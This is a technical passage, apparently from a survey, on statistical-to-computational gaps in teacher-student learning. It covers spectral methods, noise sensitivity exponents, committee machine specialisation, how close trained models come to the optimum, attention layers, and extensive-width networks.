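An algorithm at zero overlap needs something to break the symmetry. For single-index models, the spectral estimate described earlier does this as soon as α exceeds α_c, if it weights the examples by the right function of their labels.

*Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to several hidden directions. Since GAMP is close to power iteration when the overlap is tiny, the learner can instead compute the leading eigenvector of the corresponding matrix directly from the data, without side information about the teacher.

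Their calculation puts the eigenvalues from noise inside a disc of radius √(α/α_c) and the informative eigenvalue at α/α_c, so the informative one lies outside the disc only when α exceeds α_c. For the label z₁z₂, α_c is about 0.594, so at α = 1 the disc has radius 1.30 and the informative eigenvalue is at 1.68. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, two eigenvalues appeared near that position, as predicted. For sign(z₁z₂), the squared overlap of the estimate, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, is 1 − π²/(4α), which is about 0.51 at α = 5.

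Defilippis and colleagues derive the threshold from state evolution and support it with simulations, but it is still a conjecture that the eigenvalues behave this way. This is difficult to prove because the matrix for several directions repeats the same input entries many times. The method also fails on the hard parity, for which the matrix contains no signal at any fixed α.

### Noisy labels and the noise sensitivity exponent

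A finite α_c can still be very far above α_IT. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, show when this happens for even rules with noisy labels,

y = √λ σ(z) + noise of variance 1

When σ is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise sensitivity exponent β is the smallest whole number for which the average of σ(z)^β × (z² − 1) is not zero. As λ shrinks, the information-theoretic threshold for weak recovery grows like 1/λ for every β, but the threshold for GAMP grows like λ^(−β).

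The scale 1/λ is natural because each label carries information proportional to λ and the learner has d weights to find. Expanding the formula for α_c in three steps gives the exponent β.

1. Given z, the label is normal with mean √λ σ(z). Its density is the standard normal density times 1 + √λ σ(z) He₁(y) + λ σ(z)² He₂(y)/2 + …, where the term of order j contains σ(z)^j.
2. To get E[z² − 1 | y], multiply by z² − 1 and average over z. By the definition of β, every term of order below β vanishes. What remains is approximately λ^(β/2) μ He_β(y)/β!, where μ is the average of σ(z)^β × (z² − 1).
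3. Square this and average over y. The average of He_β(y)² is β!, so the result is λ^β μ²/β!, and α_c ≈ β!/(μ² λ^β).

The rest of the proof bounds the terms that the expansion drops. In effect, a first-order method has to raise the labels to the power β before it can identify the relevant direction from them, and each additional power weakens the signal relative to the noise.

The fourth Hermite polynomial, He₄, has β = 2 because He₄ × He₂ averages to zero, which rules out β = 1, but He₄² × He₂ averages to 192. At λ = 0.01, the scales 1/λ and 1/λ² are 100 and 10,000 examples per dimension.

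The constants strongly affect the width of the gap. After scaling He₄ to variance 1, μ is 192/24 = 8, and α_c ≈ 2/(64λ²) = 1/(32λ²). For small λ, the free entropy is proportional to q + ln(1 − q) + αλq⁴. Its maximum moves away from q = 0 at αλ ≈ 1.98, where the optimal overlap jumps to about 0.8, so α_IT ≈ 2/λ. At λ = 0.01, α_IT is roughly 200 and α_c roughly 310, whereas 1/λ and 1/λ² without the constants would give 100 and 10,000. Even 310 is unreliable, because the next term in the expansion of 1/α_c, about 9,200λ³, is still larger than the leading term 32λ². At λ = 0.0001 the correction is only about 3 per cent, and the thresholds are about 20,000 and three million. The gap for this rule is therefore very wide only when the labels are almost entirely noise.

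For He₂ = z² − 1, β is 1. The same formulas give 1/(2λ) for both thresholds, about 50 at λ = 0.01, so there is no gap to leading order.

In general, β is 1 exactly when the rule has a He₂ component, and 2 for most even rules without one. Defilippis and colleagues checked numerically that every even polynomial of degree below 20 has β of at most 2. They constructed rules with β of 3 and 4, but these need careful tuning. Rules like z² exp(−z²) have infinite β, and no first-order method learns them at any fixed α.

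### Hidden units as noise for one another

The same exponent appears in networks whose labels have no noise. A committee machine is a teacher with p hidden units whose outputs it adds with equal weights:

y = (σ(z₁) + … + σ(z_p))/√p

Here the number of hidden units p stays fixed while d grows, and theorists take p to be large only afterwards. Widths that grow with d need a different theory. Swapping two hidden units leaves the label unchanged, so the label is an even function of z₁ − z₂. A learner can therefore easily find the sum of the units' weight vectors and still be unable to tell the units apart. Specialisation is the point at which it can tell them apart. In two-unit simulations by Dandi and colleagues, gradient descent found only the sum, with or without data reuse.

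*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports that specialisation sets in continuously at α ≈ 2.04 for a committee of two sign units with a sign output. With many units, however, a large computational gap opens.

The size of the gap can be derived by looking at one unit at a time. Before a first-order method has learned anything about the separate units, the other p − 1 outputs act as independent random terms, and by the central limit theorem their sum is close to a normal variable with variance 1. The label is then effectively σ(z₁)/√p plus noise, which is the single-index problem above with λ = 1/p. For even activations, Defilippis and colleagues prove that GAMP's threshold for specialisation is of order p^β.

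An optimal learner needs α of only order p, because it can test complete settings of all the units at once. In a correct setting, the other units are known and no longer act as noise. A teacher with p units has p × d weights, so α = p is one example per weight and α = p^β is p^(β−1) examples per weight. For He₄ units and p = 10,000, the constant from the single-index formula gives about 300 examples per weight for GAMP, compared with about one for the optimal learner.

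If σ is not even, GAMP finds the average direction at any α, and the results on specialisation are less complete. Defilippis and colleagues derive them, without claiming a proof, from a large-p expansion that assumes all hidden units behave alike. When β is 1, GAMP specialises at α of order p. Their formula for the threshold α/p divides the variance of σ left after removing its best linear fit by the square of E[σ(z)(z² − 1)]. For ReLU units this gives 0.091/0.159, or α ≈ 0.57p, so GAMP starts to tell the units apart with fewer examples than weights. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) also finds a smooth onset for ReLU, with the specialised part of the overlap growing as the square root of the distance from the threshold.

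For tanh units, β is 2, because the average of tanh(z)² × (z² − 1) is positive while tanh has no He₂ component. GAMP stays unspecialised at least until α is of order p^(3/2), whereas order p examples per dimension are statistically enough. With 100 units, these scales are 1,000 and 100 examples per dimension. Defilippis and colleagues think p^(3/2) only reflects the accuracy of their expansion, and leave open whether the true scale is p^β, which would be 10,000 for 100 units.

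Gradient descent can have the same difficulty. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) uses a replica calculation to find sample sizes at which a specialised solution exists but is metastable, so gradient descent and Langevin dynamics have trouble reaching it.

If the k-th unit's output has variance proportional to k^(−2γ), with γ above 1/2, GAMP finds that unit's direction at α of about k^(2γβ), according to a related result that Defilippis and colleagues quote. For γ = 1 and β = 2, the tenth unit needs about 10,000 times as many examples as the first. A first-order method therefore learns the units one after another, and its test error falls gradually as the training set grows.

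## How close do trained models come to the optimum, from logistic regression to attention?

The test error of a trained model is the sum of four parts:

1. Noise: the Bayes risk, which remains even for a learner who knows the teacher.
2. Too little data: the Bayes-optimal risk at the given α, minus the Bayes risk.
3. Limits of efficient computation: GAMP's error minus the Bayes-optimal risk. This part is zero outside a hard phase.
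4. Loss, architecture and training: the model's own error minus GAMP's.

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent error in the ±1 perceptron at α = 1.35. The labels contain no noise and the data determine the teacher, so neither label noise nor limited data contributes to the error. GAMP's error is 16 per cent, so limited computation accounts for 16 points and the model for the other 4. This split assumes that GAMP is the best efficient algorithm, which theorists have proved only for first-order methods. With a given training set, better modelling can reduce only the model's share of the error.

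### Linear classifiers on the perceptron

The perceptron with normally distributed weights isolates the fourth part. Its labels have no noise and it has no hard phase, so GAMP's error is the Bayes-optimal error. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, calculated how close three standard methods come to it. Each method minimises a training loss plus the penalty λ|w|²/2. With labels y = ±1 and the model's weighted sum z, the losses are:

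- ridge regression: ½(y − z)²
- logistic regression: ln(1 + e^(−yz))
- the support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss: max(0, 1 − yz)

They proved a formula for the limiting test error of any convex loss with this penalty. The proof uses an inequality by Yehoram Gordon to replace the random optimisation problem with a much simpler one. In simulations with 1,000 weights, standard library implementations of the three methods matched the formula almost perfectly.

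With the best λ, logistic regression is only about 0.00001 above the Bayes-optimal error, so its fourth part is practically zero. Ridge regression does much worse, even with its best λ:

| Examples per weight, α | Bayes-optimal error | Ridge regression, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 2.4% |

For large α, the Bayes-optimal error is about 0.4417/α and ridge regression's is 0.2405/√α. As λ shrinks to zero, logistic regression and the support vector machine both approach the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The max-margin classifier's error is about 0.500/α. To reach 1 per cent error, the optimal learner needs about 44 examples per weight, the max-margin classifier 50 and ridge regression 580.

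The error of ridge regression falls slowly as α grows because the method fits a linear function to labels that are signs. For a standard normal z, sign(z) equals √(2/π) z plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and acts as noise in the regression. Relative to the linear part, the remainder has variance (1 − 2/π)/(2/π) = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571. The linear-regression formula from the second section with Δ = 0.571 therefore gives the ridge column of the table. For large α, the estimation error m is about 0.571/α, and the classification error is about √m/π = 0.2405/√α. The best penalty is also 0.571 for every α, which agrees with the value of 0.5708 that Aubin and colleagues first found numerically.

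The penalty matters most when there are about as many examples as weights. Without a penalty, least squares at α = 1 fits every label exactly, including the remainder, and its test error is 50 per cent, no better than chance. For the logistic and hinge losses, the best λ falls towards zero as α grows, and a fixed λ gives a slower rate than 1/α.

Standard bounds from statistical learning theory would not have predicted these results, because they hold for all weight vectors at once and guarantee only an error of order 1/√α. Aubin and colleagues cite a replica calculation that found weight vectors with errors this large. The bounds are therefore tight, but they do not describe the weights that training finds.

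A model must also have the right form to perform well. On a teacher similar to the symmetric door, whose label depends only on the size of z, Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression does very poorly. When both labels are equally common, any classifier of the form sign(x·w) is wrong half the time, because changing the sign of x reverses its answer but not the label. The Bayes risk is zero, so once there are enough examples for GAMP to succeed, all of this error is in the fourth part, and more data do not reduce it.

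### A loss that reaches the optimum

Aubin and colleagues also constructed a loss and a penalty whose minimiser is Bayes-optimal. The idea is to make training imitate GAMP. In line 2 of GAMP, the learner replaces its estimate ẑ with the posterior mean of z given the label. The version of GAMP that minimises a training loss ℓ instead moves ẑ to the z that minimises

ℓ(y, z) + (z − ẑ)²/(2m)

The two steps are the same for every ẑ if the minimum value of this expression, as a function of ẑ, is −ln p(y | ẑ). Here p(y | ẑ) is the probability of the label when z is normal with mean ẑ and variance m. Solving for the loss gives

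ℓ(y, z) = maximum over ẑ of [ −ln p(y | ẑ) − (z − ẑ)²/(2m) ]

where m = 1 − q at the Bayes-optimal overlap. The penalty follows from the prior in the same way.

In linear regression with noise variance Δ, p is normal with variance Δ + m, and the formula gives the loss (y − z)²/(2Δ). With a normal prior, the penalty is w²/2. Neither term depends on m, and minimizing their sum is ridge regression with penalty Δ, the optimal method from the first section.

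For the perceptron, the penalty is again w²/2, but the loss is different. It is infinite if z has the wrong sign, because a noiseless teacher produces no wrong training labels. On the correct side it falls towards zero over a distance of about √(1 − q), so its shape depends on α through q.

Aubin and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the Bayes-optimal error, under a log-concavity condition on the prior and the label rule. The learner must know the prior, the label rule and q. For the perceptron, the practical gain over tuned logistic regression is negligible, but the result shows that minimising a training loss does not by itself prevent optimal prediction. Inside a hard phase, the earlier bound on first-order methods still applies.

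Later work extended the analysis beyond convex losses. In 2025, Matteo Vilucchio and co-workers proved the replica formula for some non-convex losses in single-index models. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) studies general training losses with several weight vectors, using the Kac-Rice formula, a tool for counting the points where a random function has zero slope.

*Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) compares trained weights with those of Bayes-optimal AMP at large α. For smooth label rules, it finds that the distance between AMP's weights and the teacher's, both scaled to length 1, shrinks as 1/√α. The constant in this rate is a minimum over functions of the label and the weighted sum. In linear regression, the minimising function is the residual y − z, and the distance is √(Δ/α), consistent with the excess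 risk of Δ/α found earlier.

### Predicting from one hidden token

Attention layers, used in large language models, take a sequence of vectors called tokens and output a weighted sum of them. The weights depend on the tokens, so the layer can pick out the relevant one. Duranthon and colleagues study this ability with single-location regression, where the label depends on one token at a hidden position.

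The teacher consists of two hidden vectors, k* and v*, with normally distributed entries. Each example has L tokens x₁ to x_L, and one of them, at position ε, is relevant. The label is

y = x_ε·v*/√d

and the vector k* helps the learner find ε. Let χ_l = x_l·k*/√d be the projection of token l onto k*. In the spiked version of the task, χ has mean √ν for the relevant token and mean 0 for the others. In the max version, all tokens have the same distribution, and token l is the relevant one with probability proportional to e^(νχ_l). As ν grows, this becomes the token with the largest χ. In both versions, ν = 0 means that the tokens carry no information about the position.

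Even a learner who knows k* and v* makes errors, because it can only guess the position. Let p_l be the probability that token l is relevant, given the tokens. The best prediction under squared loss is p₁z₁ + … + p_Lz_L, where z_l = x_l·v*/√d. The z_l are independent with variance 1, so if the relevant token is ε, the expected squared error is 1 − 2p_ε + Σ p_l². Averaging over ε gives

Bayes risk = 1 − E[p₁² + … + p_L²]

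With no signal and three tokens, every p_l is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. If the probabilities were always 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the risk would be 0.34. All of this error is noise as the first part defines it, even though the labels have no noise.

A softmax attention layer with trainable vectors k and v predicts Σ s_l (x_l·v/√d), where s_l is proportional to e^(x_l·k/√d) and the s_l sum to 1. The true probabilities p_l have the same form, with exponent √ν χ_l in the spiked version and ν χ_l in the max version. Softmax attention therefore reaches the Bayes risk when v = v* and k is a suitable multiple of k*.

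Linear attention replaces s_l with 1 + x_l·k/√d. In the spiked version, its lowest risk with unlimited data is

1 − (L + ν(L − 1)) / (L² + ν(L − 1))

which falls only like 1/ν, whereas the risk of softmax falls exponentially. The table gives the lowest risk of each layer with unlimited data:

| Task | Softmax (equals the Bayes risk) | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, L = 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
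| No signal, L equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Spiked, L = 3, ν = 1 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Spiked, L = 2, ν = 10 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Max, L = 3, ν infinite | 0 | 0.43 |
| Max, L = 100, ν infinite | 0 | 0.93 |

The weights of linear attention do not add up to 1, so it cannot adjust to the length of the sequence, which is why it does worse in the second row. The weights also grow only in proportion to χ, so with many tokens the irrelevant ones together outweigh the relevant one. Duranthon and colleagues also tested a sigmoid applied to each token and a normalised function that grows more slowly than the exponential. Their risks were between those of linear attention and softmax.

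### Attention with limited data

With n = αd examples, softmax attention is no longer optimal. For sequences of length 3 and noiseless labels, Duranthon and colleagues minimised squared loss plus separate penalties on k and v, with the penalties tuned for the lowest test risk. Their prediction for the minimiser comes from the replica method, which is not a proof here. It involves six numbers that solve a set of equations.

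To test the prediction, they trained both layers on large problems, with √(nd) = 10,000. Training started from random points and used L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients. The test risk of the trained layers agreed closely with the prediction. Softmax had a lower risk than linear attention in every setting tested, but its risk stayed above the Bayes-optimal curve, and the gap closed as α grew.

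Training sometimes failed when the penalties and the signal were small. In the max version with both penalties at 0.03, random starts ended above the lowest training loss, while runs that started from the teacher's vectors matched the theory. In the spiked version with ν = 1, theory and simulation also disagreed at small penalties. Duranthon and colleagues suggest that the replica-symmetry assumption or numerical errors may be responsible.

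The case without a signal can be worked out by hand, and it shows why the trained layer is not optimal. A strong penalty on k makes softmax attention average the three tokens, so only v remains to be learned. The average explains a third of the label's variance, and the rest acts as independent normal noise. Training v is therefore ridge regression with a noise-to-signal ratio of 2. The formula from the second section with Δ = 2 gives the overlap q with v*, and the test risk is 1 − q/3:

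| Examples per weight, α | Overlap q with v* | Risk of the averaging layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The Bayes-optimal risk is 2/3 for every α above 1. The optimal learner can use the training labels to work out which token was relevant, information that the averaging layer ignores. If the current estimate of v* predicts 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 for the three tokens and the label is 1.0, the first token is probably the relevant one. The learner can then give that token more weight, which improves the estimate of v*. This works only in training, because a test sequence has no label.

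### The hard phase in single-location regression

When the labels have no noise, the Bayes-optimal curve jumps at α_IT = 1 for any sequence length and any signal strength. This threshold follows from counting equations. A learner with unlimited time can try all Lⁿ ways to choose one relevant token per example, and each choice gives n linear equations for the d entries of v*. Every choice has solutions if n is less than d, but only the correct choice does if n is greater than d.

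Knowing v* is enough to identify the relevant token in every training example, because only that token reproduces the label. In the spiked version, the learner then has to estimate k* from n noisy copies, and the estimate's overlap with k* is αν/(1 + αν). The Bayes-optimal risk equals the Bayes risk of a task whose signal strength is multiplied by this factor. For L = 3 and ν = 1, it is about 0.57 just above α = 1 and 0.51 at α = 4, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.48. The second part of the error is thus about 0.03 at α = 4, where the optimal learner already does better than linear attention with unlimited data.

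Efficient algorithms need more examples to find v*. In Appendix B, Duranthon and colleagues write the free entropy as a function of two overlaps, one with k* and one with v*, and find that it has either one or two maxima. They define the algorithmic threshold α_AMP, which they write α_alg, as the smallest α above which the free entropy always has a single maximum. Between α = 1 and α_AMP, GAMP stops at the lower of two maxima, as in the hard phase of the perceptron.

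Iterating the equations in Appendix C, starting from overlaps of 0.1 and 0.99, locates the two maxima. The plots show the resulting errors and overlaps for both versions of the task, with noiseless labels and a range of signal strengths and sequence lengths. The hard phase narrows as the signal gets stronger and widens as the sequences get longer. For any fixed sequence length, α_AMP is finite, so the hard phase does not affect the results for unlimited data.

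They suggest that sparsity is the cause. If one joins the L tokens into a single vector of length Ld, the label depends on only one block of d entries, so a fraction (L − 1)/L of the weights are zero. This resembles compressed sensing, which also has a hard phase, except that here the non-zero block changes from one example to the next.

For α above α_AMP, GAMP reaches the optimum, so all of a trained attention layer's excess over the optimal curve belongs to the fourth part. Inside the hard phase, some of the excess is due to limited computation, so comparing the layer only with the Bayes-optimal curve would attribute too much of it to the layer.

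Two studies extend single-location regression. *Understanding axial attention in TSFMs through single location regression* (2026) applies it to time-series forecasting models that use attention along one axis of a data table and then along the other. It shows that such a layer with the teacher's own vectors approaches the Bayes risk in a suitable limit. The architecture can therefore represent a near-optimal predictor, but this result doesn't show that training finds it. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) averages several attention heads, each with its own weights, in a task with several hidden features. It minimises a regularised training loss at finite α and studies the sample sizes at which different heads learn different features.

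### Attention with several layers

Every layer of a deep attention network outputs combinations of the original tokens, so the final output depends on the input only through its projections onto the layers' weight vectors. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* therefore treats the network as a multi-index model. The paper assumes tied weights, meaning that the same matrix produces the keys and the queries, the vectors that an attention layer compares.

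With two layers, two tokens and one weight vector per layer, no first-order method learns anything below α ≈ 0.14. Above that value, GAMP learns the second layer, and above α ≈ 0.79 it also learns the first. In a three-layer network, GAMP also learns the last layer first, and the other two layers appear to share a threshold. In the two-layer problem, GAMP ends at the same error whether or not it starts with a strong hint about the teacher, which suggests that there is no hard phase and the third part is zero.

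The order is the same within a single run. At α = 1.2, GAMP learned the second layer within a few iterations and began to learn the first only after about ten. Stochastic gradient descent learned the layers in the same order in runs at α = 15 that reused each batch for three steps. These runs do not show how close gradient descent comes to the optimum at smaller α. The order may depend on the task, since a small transformer that learned to classify real questions settled its first layer before its second.

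### Attention matrices as wide as the tokens

The models so far have only a few hidden directions, but the key and query matrices in practical attention layers have a width comparable to the token dimension d. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025) study this case for a single layer with tied weights in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*. The unknown is a symmetric d × d matrix S = WWᵀ (up to scaling), where W has width r = ρd. The layer compares every pair of its T tokens through S and applies softmax to each row of the results. Since S has on the order of d² entries, the natural measure of sample size is n/d².

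With a softmax teacher, the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero at a finite sample size, which for ρ below 1 is

n/d² = (ρ − ρ²/2) / (T(T + 1)/2 − 1)

Counting unknowns and equations gives the same result. A symmetric matrix of rank ρd has about (ρ − ρ²/2)d² free entries. Each example involves T(T + 1)/2 different comparisons between tokens, but the label determines one fewer value because adding the same number to every comparison leaves the softmax unchanged. With two tokens, for instance, the two output rows determine two differences between the three comparisons. For T = 2, ρ = 0.5 and d = 100, the matrix has about 3,750 free entries and each example determines two values, so the threshold is 1,875 examples.

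A hardmax teacher marks only the largest entry in each row, so its labels are discrete and the optimal error never reaches zero. In the two-token case that Boncoraglio and colleagues solved, the error falls at a rate consistent with 1/n. Softmax labels are therefore far more informative than hardmax ones, as real-valued labels were more informative than signs in the earlier sections.

Boncoraglio and colleagues derived these results with the replica method and found that AMP with d = 100 followed the predicted curves. They also trained the softmax layer with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. A single run had a higher error than the optimum, but averaging the estimates of S from many random starting points gave an error compatible with the optimum. Here the fourth part comes from relying on one run, and averaging removes it, much as the posterior mean does better than a single teacher drawn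 from the posterior.

Both single and averaged runs appeared to need about as many samples as the optimal learner to recover S perfectly. Boncoraglio and colleagues say that nobody yet understands why gradient descent does this well on a non-convex loss.

Their formulas extend in principle to several layers, but evaluating them requires solving an open problem about correlated noisy matrices. According to *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026), analyses of both the optimum and the trained minimiser have been tractable only for one layer with one head and tied weights. That paper instead follows training over time and finds a fast and a slow stage of learning.

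## Does the gap appear in neural networks as wide as their inputs?

Whether the gap appears depends on the teacher's activation function and on how evenly its hidden units contribute to the label. With quadratic activations, a polynomial-time algorithm reaches the Bayes-optimal error in every setting tried so far. With ReLU or tanh units that all contribute equally, Adam and Monte Carlo samplers get stuck at errors above the optimum, and the time they need to escape grows exponentially with d. If a few units contribute much more than the rest, Adam comes close to the optimum. Most of the theory relies on the replica method or similar heuristics, so simulations matter more here than for generalised linear models.

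### Why the problem needs about d² examples

The teacher has one hidden layer of k units, with k proportional to d:

y = (v₁σ(z₁) + … + v_kσ(z_k))/√k + noise, with zᵢ = wᵢ·x/√d

The committee machines of the earlier sections have the same form, but their number of units stays fixed as d grows. Here d = 200 and k = 100 give 20,000 unknown weights, which grow in number like d². The output weights vᵢ, called readouts, add only 100 more. In their 2025 paper on deep networks, Barbier and colleagues show that knowing the readouts in advance does not change the optimal error in the limit.

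Expanding σ in Hermite polynomials splits the label into a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts. For d = 200 and readouts that average to zero, the parts compare as follows:

| Part of the label | Coefficients | Share of variance, ReLU | Share of variance, tanh(2z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 73% | 84% |
| Quadratic | 20,100 | 23% | 0% |
| Cubic and higher | more than 1.3 million | 3% | 16% |

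When the number of examples n is proportional to d, a learner can estimate the linear part of the target, but the other parts have far too many coefficients to estimate and act as noise. Linear regression is then Bayes-optimal. Hugo Cui and co-workers found this in 2023 with the replica method, and others later proved it. For ReLU units, the excess error levels off at about 27 per cent of the variance, and no method does better until n is of order d².

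Even d² examples are too few to estimate the cubic coefficients one by one. But the 20,000 weights determine all of them, so a learner that finds the individual hidden units also learns the higher-order parts. Finding the individual units is called specialisation, as in committee machines.

### Quadratic activations

In 2024, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the optimal error for σ(z) = z² with equal readouts and normally distributed weights. Without noise, the label is

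y = xᵀSx/d, with S = (w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_kw_kᵀ)/k

This is linear in the entries of the symmetric matrix S, and the learner knows the products xᵢxⱼ that multiply them, so the problem is a linear regression with about d²/2 unknowns. It is harder than ordinary regression because the entries of S are not independent under the prior.

As in generalised linear models, two coupled equations determine the error. Let m be the sum of the squared errors on the entries of S, divided by d. Without label noise, the equations are

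r = 2n/(d²m) and m = D(r)

The ratio 2n/d² is the number of labels per unknown, so the first equation is the same as r = α/m in noiseless linear regression. The function D(r) takes the place of the one-weight problem. It is the smallest error with which one can estimate the whole matrix S from a noisy copy, where the noise is a symmetric normal matrix whose eigenvalues have variance 1/r. Random matrix theory gives

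D(r) = 1/r − (4π²/(3r²)) ∫ p_r(s)³ ds

where p_r is the density of the eigenvalues of the noisy copy. It depends only on r and k/d.

The equations can be checked when the teacher is very wide. As k/d grows, the fluctuations of S around its mean approach independent normal variables, and the equations reduce to those of noiseless linear regression. The error, scaled to be 1 without data, is then 1 − 2n/d², which has the same form as the earlier 1 − α.

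The error reaches zero at

n/d² = ρ − ρ²/2 if ρ = k/d is at most 1, and n/d² = 1/2 for wider teachers

For d = 200 and k = 100, this is 15,000 examples, about one for each free entry of S, counted as for the attention matrices in the previous section. S has fewer free entries than the network's 20,000 weights because rotating the hidden units' weight vectors among themselves leaves S unchanged.

The error falls to zero continuously, without the jump that a single quadratic unit shows at α = 1. Maillard and colleagues also found no hard phase. Their algorithm, GAMP-RIE, applies GAMP to the entries of S, but its last step keeps the eigenvectors of the noisy estimate of S and adjusts the eigenvalues, instead of using a prior for one weight at a time. It reached the predicted optimal error in every setting they examined.

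Their derivation uses the replica method. They also outline a three-step proof, but two of the steps were conjectures at the time. In a later paper on general activations, discussed below, Barbier and colleagues cite a rigorous 2025 proof by Xu and co-workers for this quadratic case.

Gradient descent performs surprisingly well on this problem, although the loss is non-convex when k is less than d. Maillard and colleagues trained students from random starting weights with k = d/2 and d = 100 or 200. Without label noise, the error was almost exactly twice the optimum, the same factor as for a single teacher drawn from the posterior in the one-weight example in the first section. Averaging the predictions of 64 runs from different starting points gave an error consistent with the optimum, as in the attention experiments of Boncoraglio and colleagues.

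They offer a partial explanation. Any matrix S is a combination of the training matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ plus a remainder that the data do not constrain. The remainder left by a single run depends on its starting point. Averaging over many starting points plausibly cancels it, and the Bayes-optimal learner would also set it to zero. They conjecture, but do not prove, that randomly initialised gradient descent samples the posterior in this noiseless problem.

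Averaging is less effective with noisy labels. When the noise had standard deviation 0.25, the averaged error was close to the optimum for small samples but above it for larger ones. Beyond n/d² of about 0.3, every starting point led to the same function, so averaging changed nothing. A penalty on the weights did not close the gap either. Since GAMP-RIE reaches the optimum, this excess error comes from the loss and the training method, not from a limit on efficient computation.

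### Two phases for ReLU and tanh

For general activations, one hidden layer can learn in two ways. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, worked out when the optimal learner switches from one to the other. If the readouts average to zero, their formula for the excess error is

(quadratic variance) × (1 − R) + average of v²(g(1) − g(Q(v)))

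R measures how well the learner recovers the quadratic part of the label, and Q(v) is the learner's overlap with the hidden units whose readout is v. The function g collects the cubic and higher parts, so g(1) is their total variance. The linear part does not appear because d² examples determine it completely.

In the universal phase, Q is zero for every unit. The learner fits the quadratic part, and the cubic and higher parts remain as noise. The phase is called universal because the error does not depend on the distribution of the weights, and simulations with ±1 and normal weights match the same formula. An odd activation such as tanh has no quadratic part, so the error stays constant throughout this phase, at g(1) ≈ 0.103 for tanh(2z).

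In the specialised phase, the learner's units align with individual teacher units, and the cubic and higher parts of the activation become useful. A purely quadratic teacher with normal weights has no such phase, because rotating its hidden units leaves the labels unchanged. Adding any higher-order part to the activation breaks this symmetry. Restricting the weights to ±1 also breaks it, because rotated weights generally take other values.

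The readouts determine when each unit specialises. If all readouts are equal, nearly all units specialise together. If they take the four values ±3/√5 and ±1/√5, the units with readouts ±3/√5 specialise first. For normally distributed readouts, the theory predicts an infinite sequence of transitions, starting with the largest readouts. Barbier and colleagues note in their deep-network paper that varied readouts also make the first transition happen earlier.

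Barbier and colleagues do not expect the formulas in the shallow-network paper to be exact, because they approximate when treating the quadratic part of the activation. In the deep-network paper they conjecture that the one-layer formulas are exact when the activation has no quadratic part. For the purely quadratic teacher, the free entropy from their formulas is within about 1 per cent of the exact value, but the formulas wrongly predict specialisation at some widths. They suspect numerical error, since the free entropy is almost flat there.

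The theory extends to inputs with correlated features. In one test, Barbier and colleagues reduced MNIST images to 12 × 12 pixels and labelled them with a random tanh network. The measured error followed the theory for normally distributed inputs with the same covariance, except when examples were scarce. They attribute the deviation to a few very large eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The labels in this test were artificial, as in the experiments by Pesce and colleagues.

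### Where training stalls

The equations for the optimum usually have several solutions. The universal solution continues to exist after the specialised one has become optimal, like the low peak of the free entropy in the perceptron's hard phase. The experiments in the two 2025 papers show that several algorithms end near it:

| Algorithm | Start | Result where the specialised solution is optimal |
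|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Teacher's weights | Specialised solution |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Random | Universal solution, then a very slow descent |
| Extended GAMP-RIE | No information | Universal solution |
| Adam, ReLU units | Random | Plateau at twice the universal error |
| Adam, tanh units | Random | Plateau at about the universal error |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the posterior by moving through weight space along simulated physical trajectories. For the one-layer teachers in the table, which have discrete readouts, including equal readouts, the time that Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took to leave the plateau grew exponentially with d. When the weights were ±1, a different sampler specialised only if it started near the teacher, and from a random start it could do worse than the universal solution.

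For ReLU units, Adam ends at twice the universal error, the level for a single sample from the universal phase. Barbier and colleagues tested this interpretation with students wider than the teacher. If a learner averages s independent samples from a phase, its excess error is (s + 1)/s times that of the full average. With d = 200, 100 teacher units and 500 student units, Adam's error matched this formula for s = 5, or 1.2 times the universal error, as if the wide student contained five separate samples. The extra width therefore removed most of the additional error from using a single sample, but the student still did not specialise.

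With tanh units, the unspecialised student is effectively a linear model fitted to a noisy linear target. One run of Adam is nearly optimal for this task, so its error plateaus close to the universal error.

The evidence for a hard phase is weaker when the readouts are normally distributed. Barbier and colleagues call their tests inconclusive. In the shallow-network paper, half of Adam's error, which is the fair comparison for a single sample, fell below the universal curve at large sample sizes. However, those runs were stopped based on the test loss, which makes Adam look somewhat better than it would in practice.

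The exponential escape times of two algorithms at moderate d suggest a barrier but do not prove that the problem is hard. The theorem that covers first-order methods for the perceptron has no counterpart here. Barbier and colleagues leave open whether GAMP-RIE is the best polynomial-time method for these teachers.

### Two or more hidden layers

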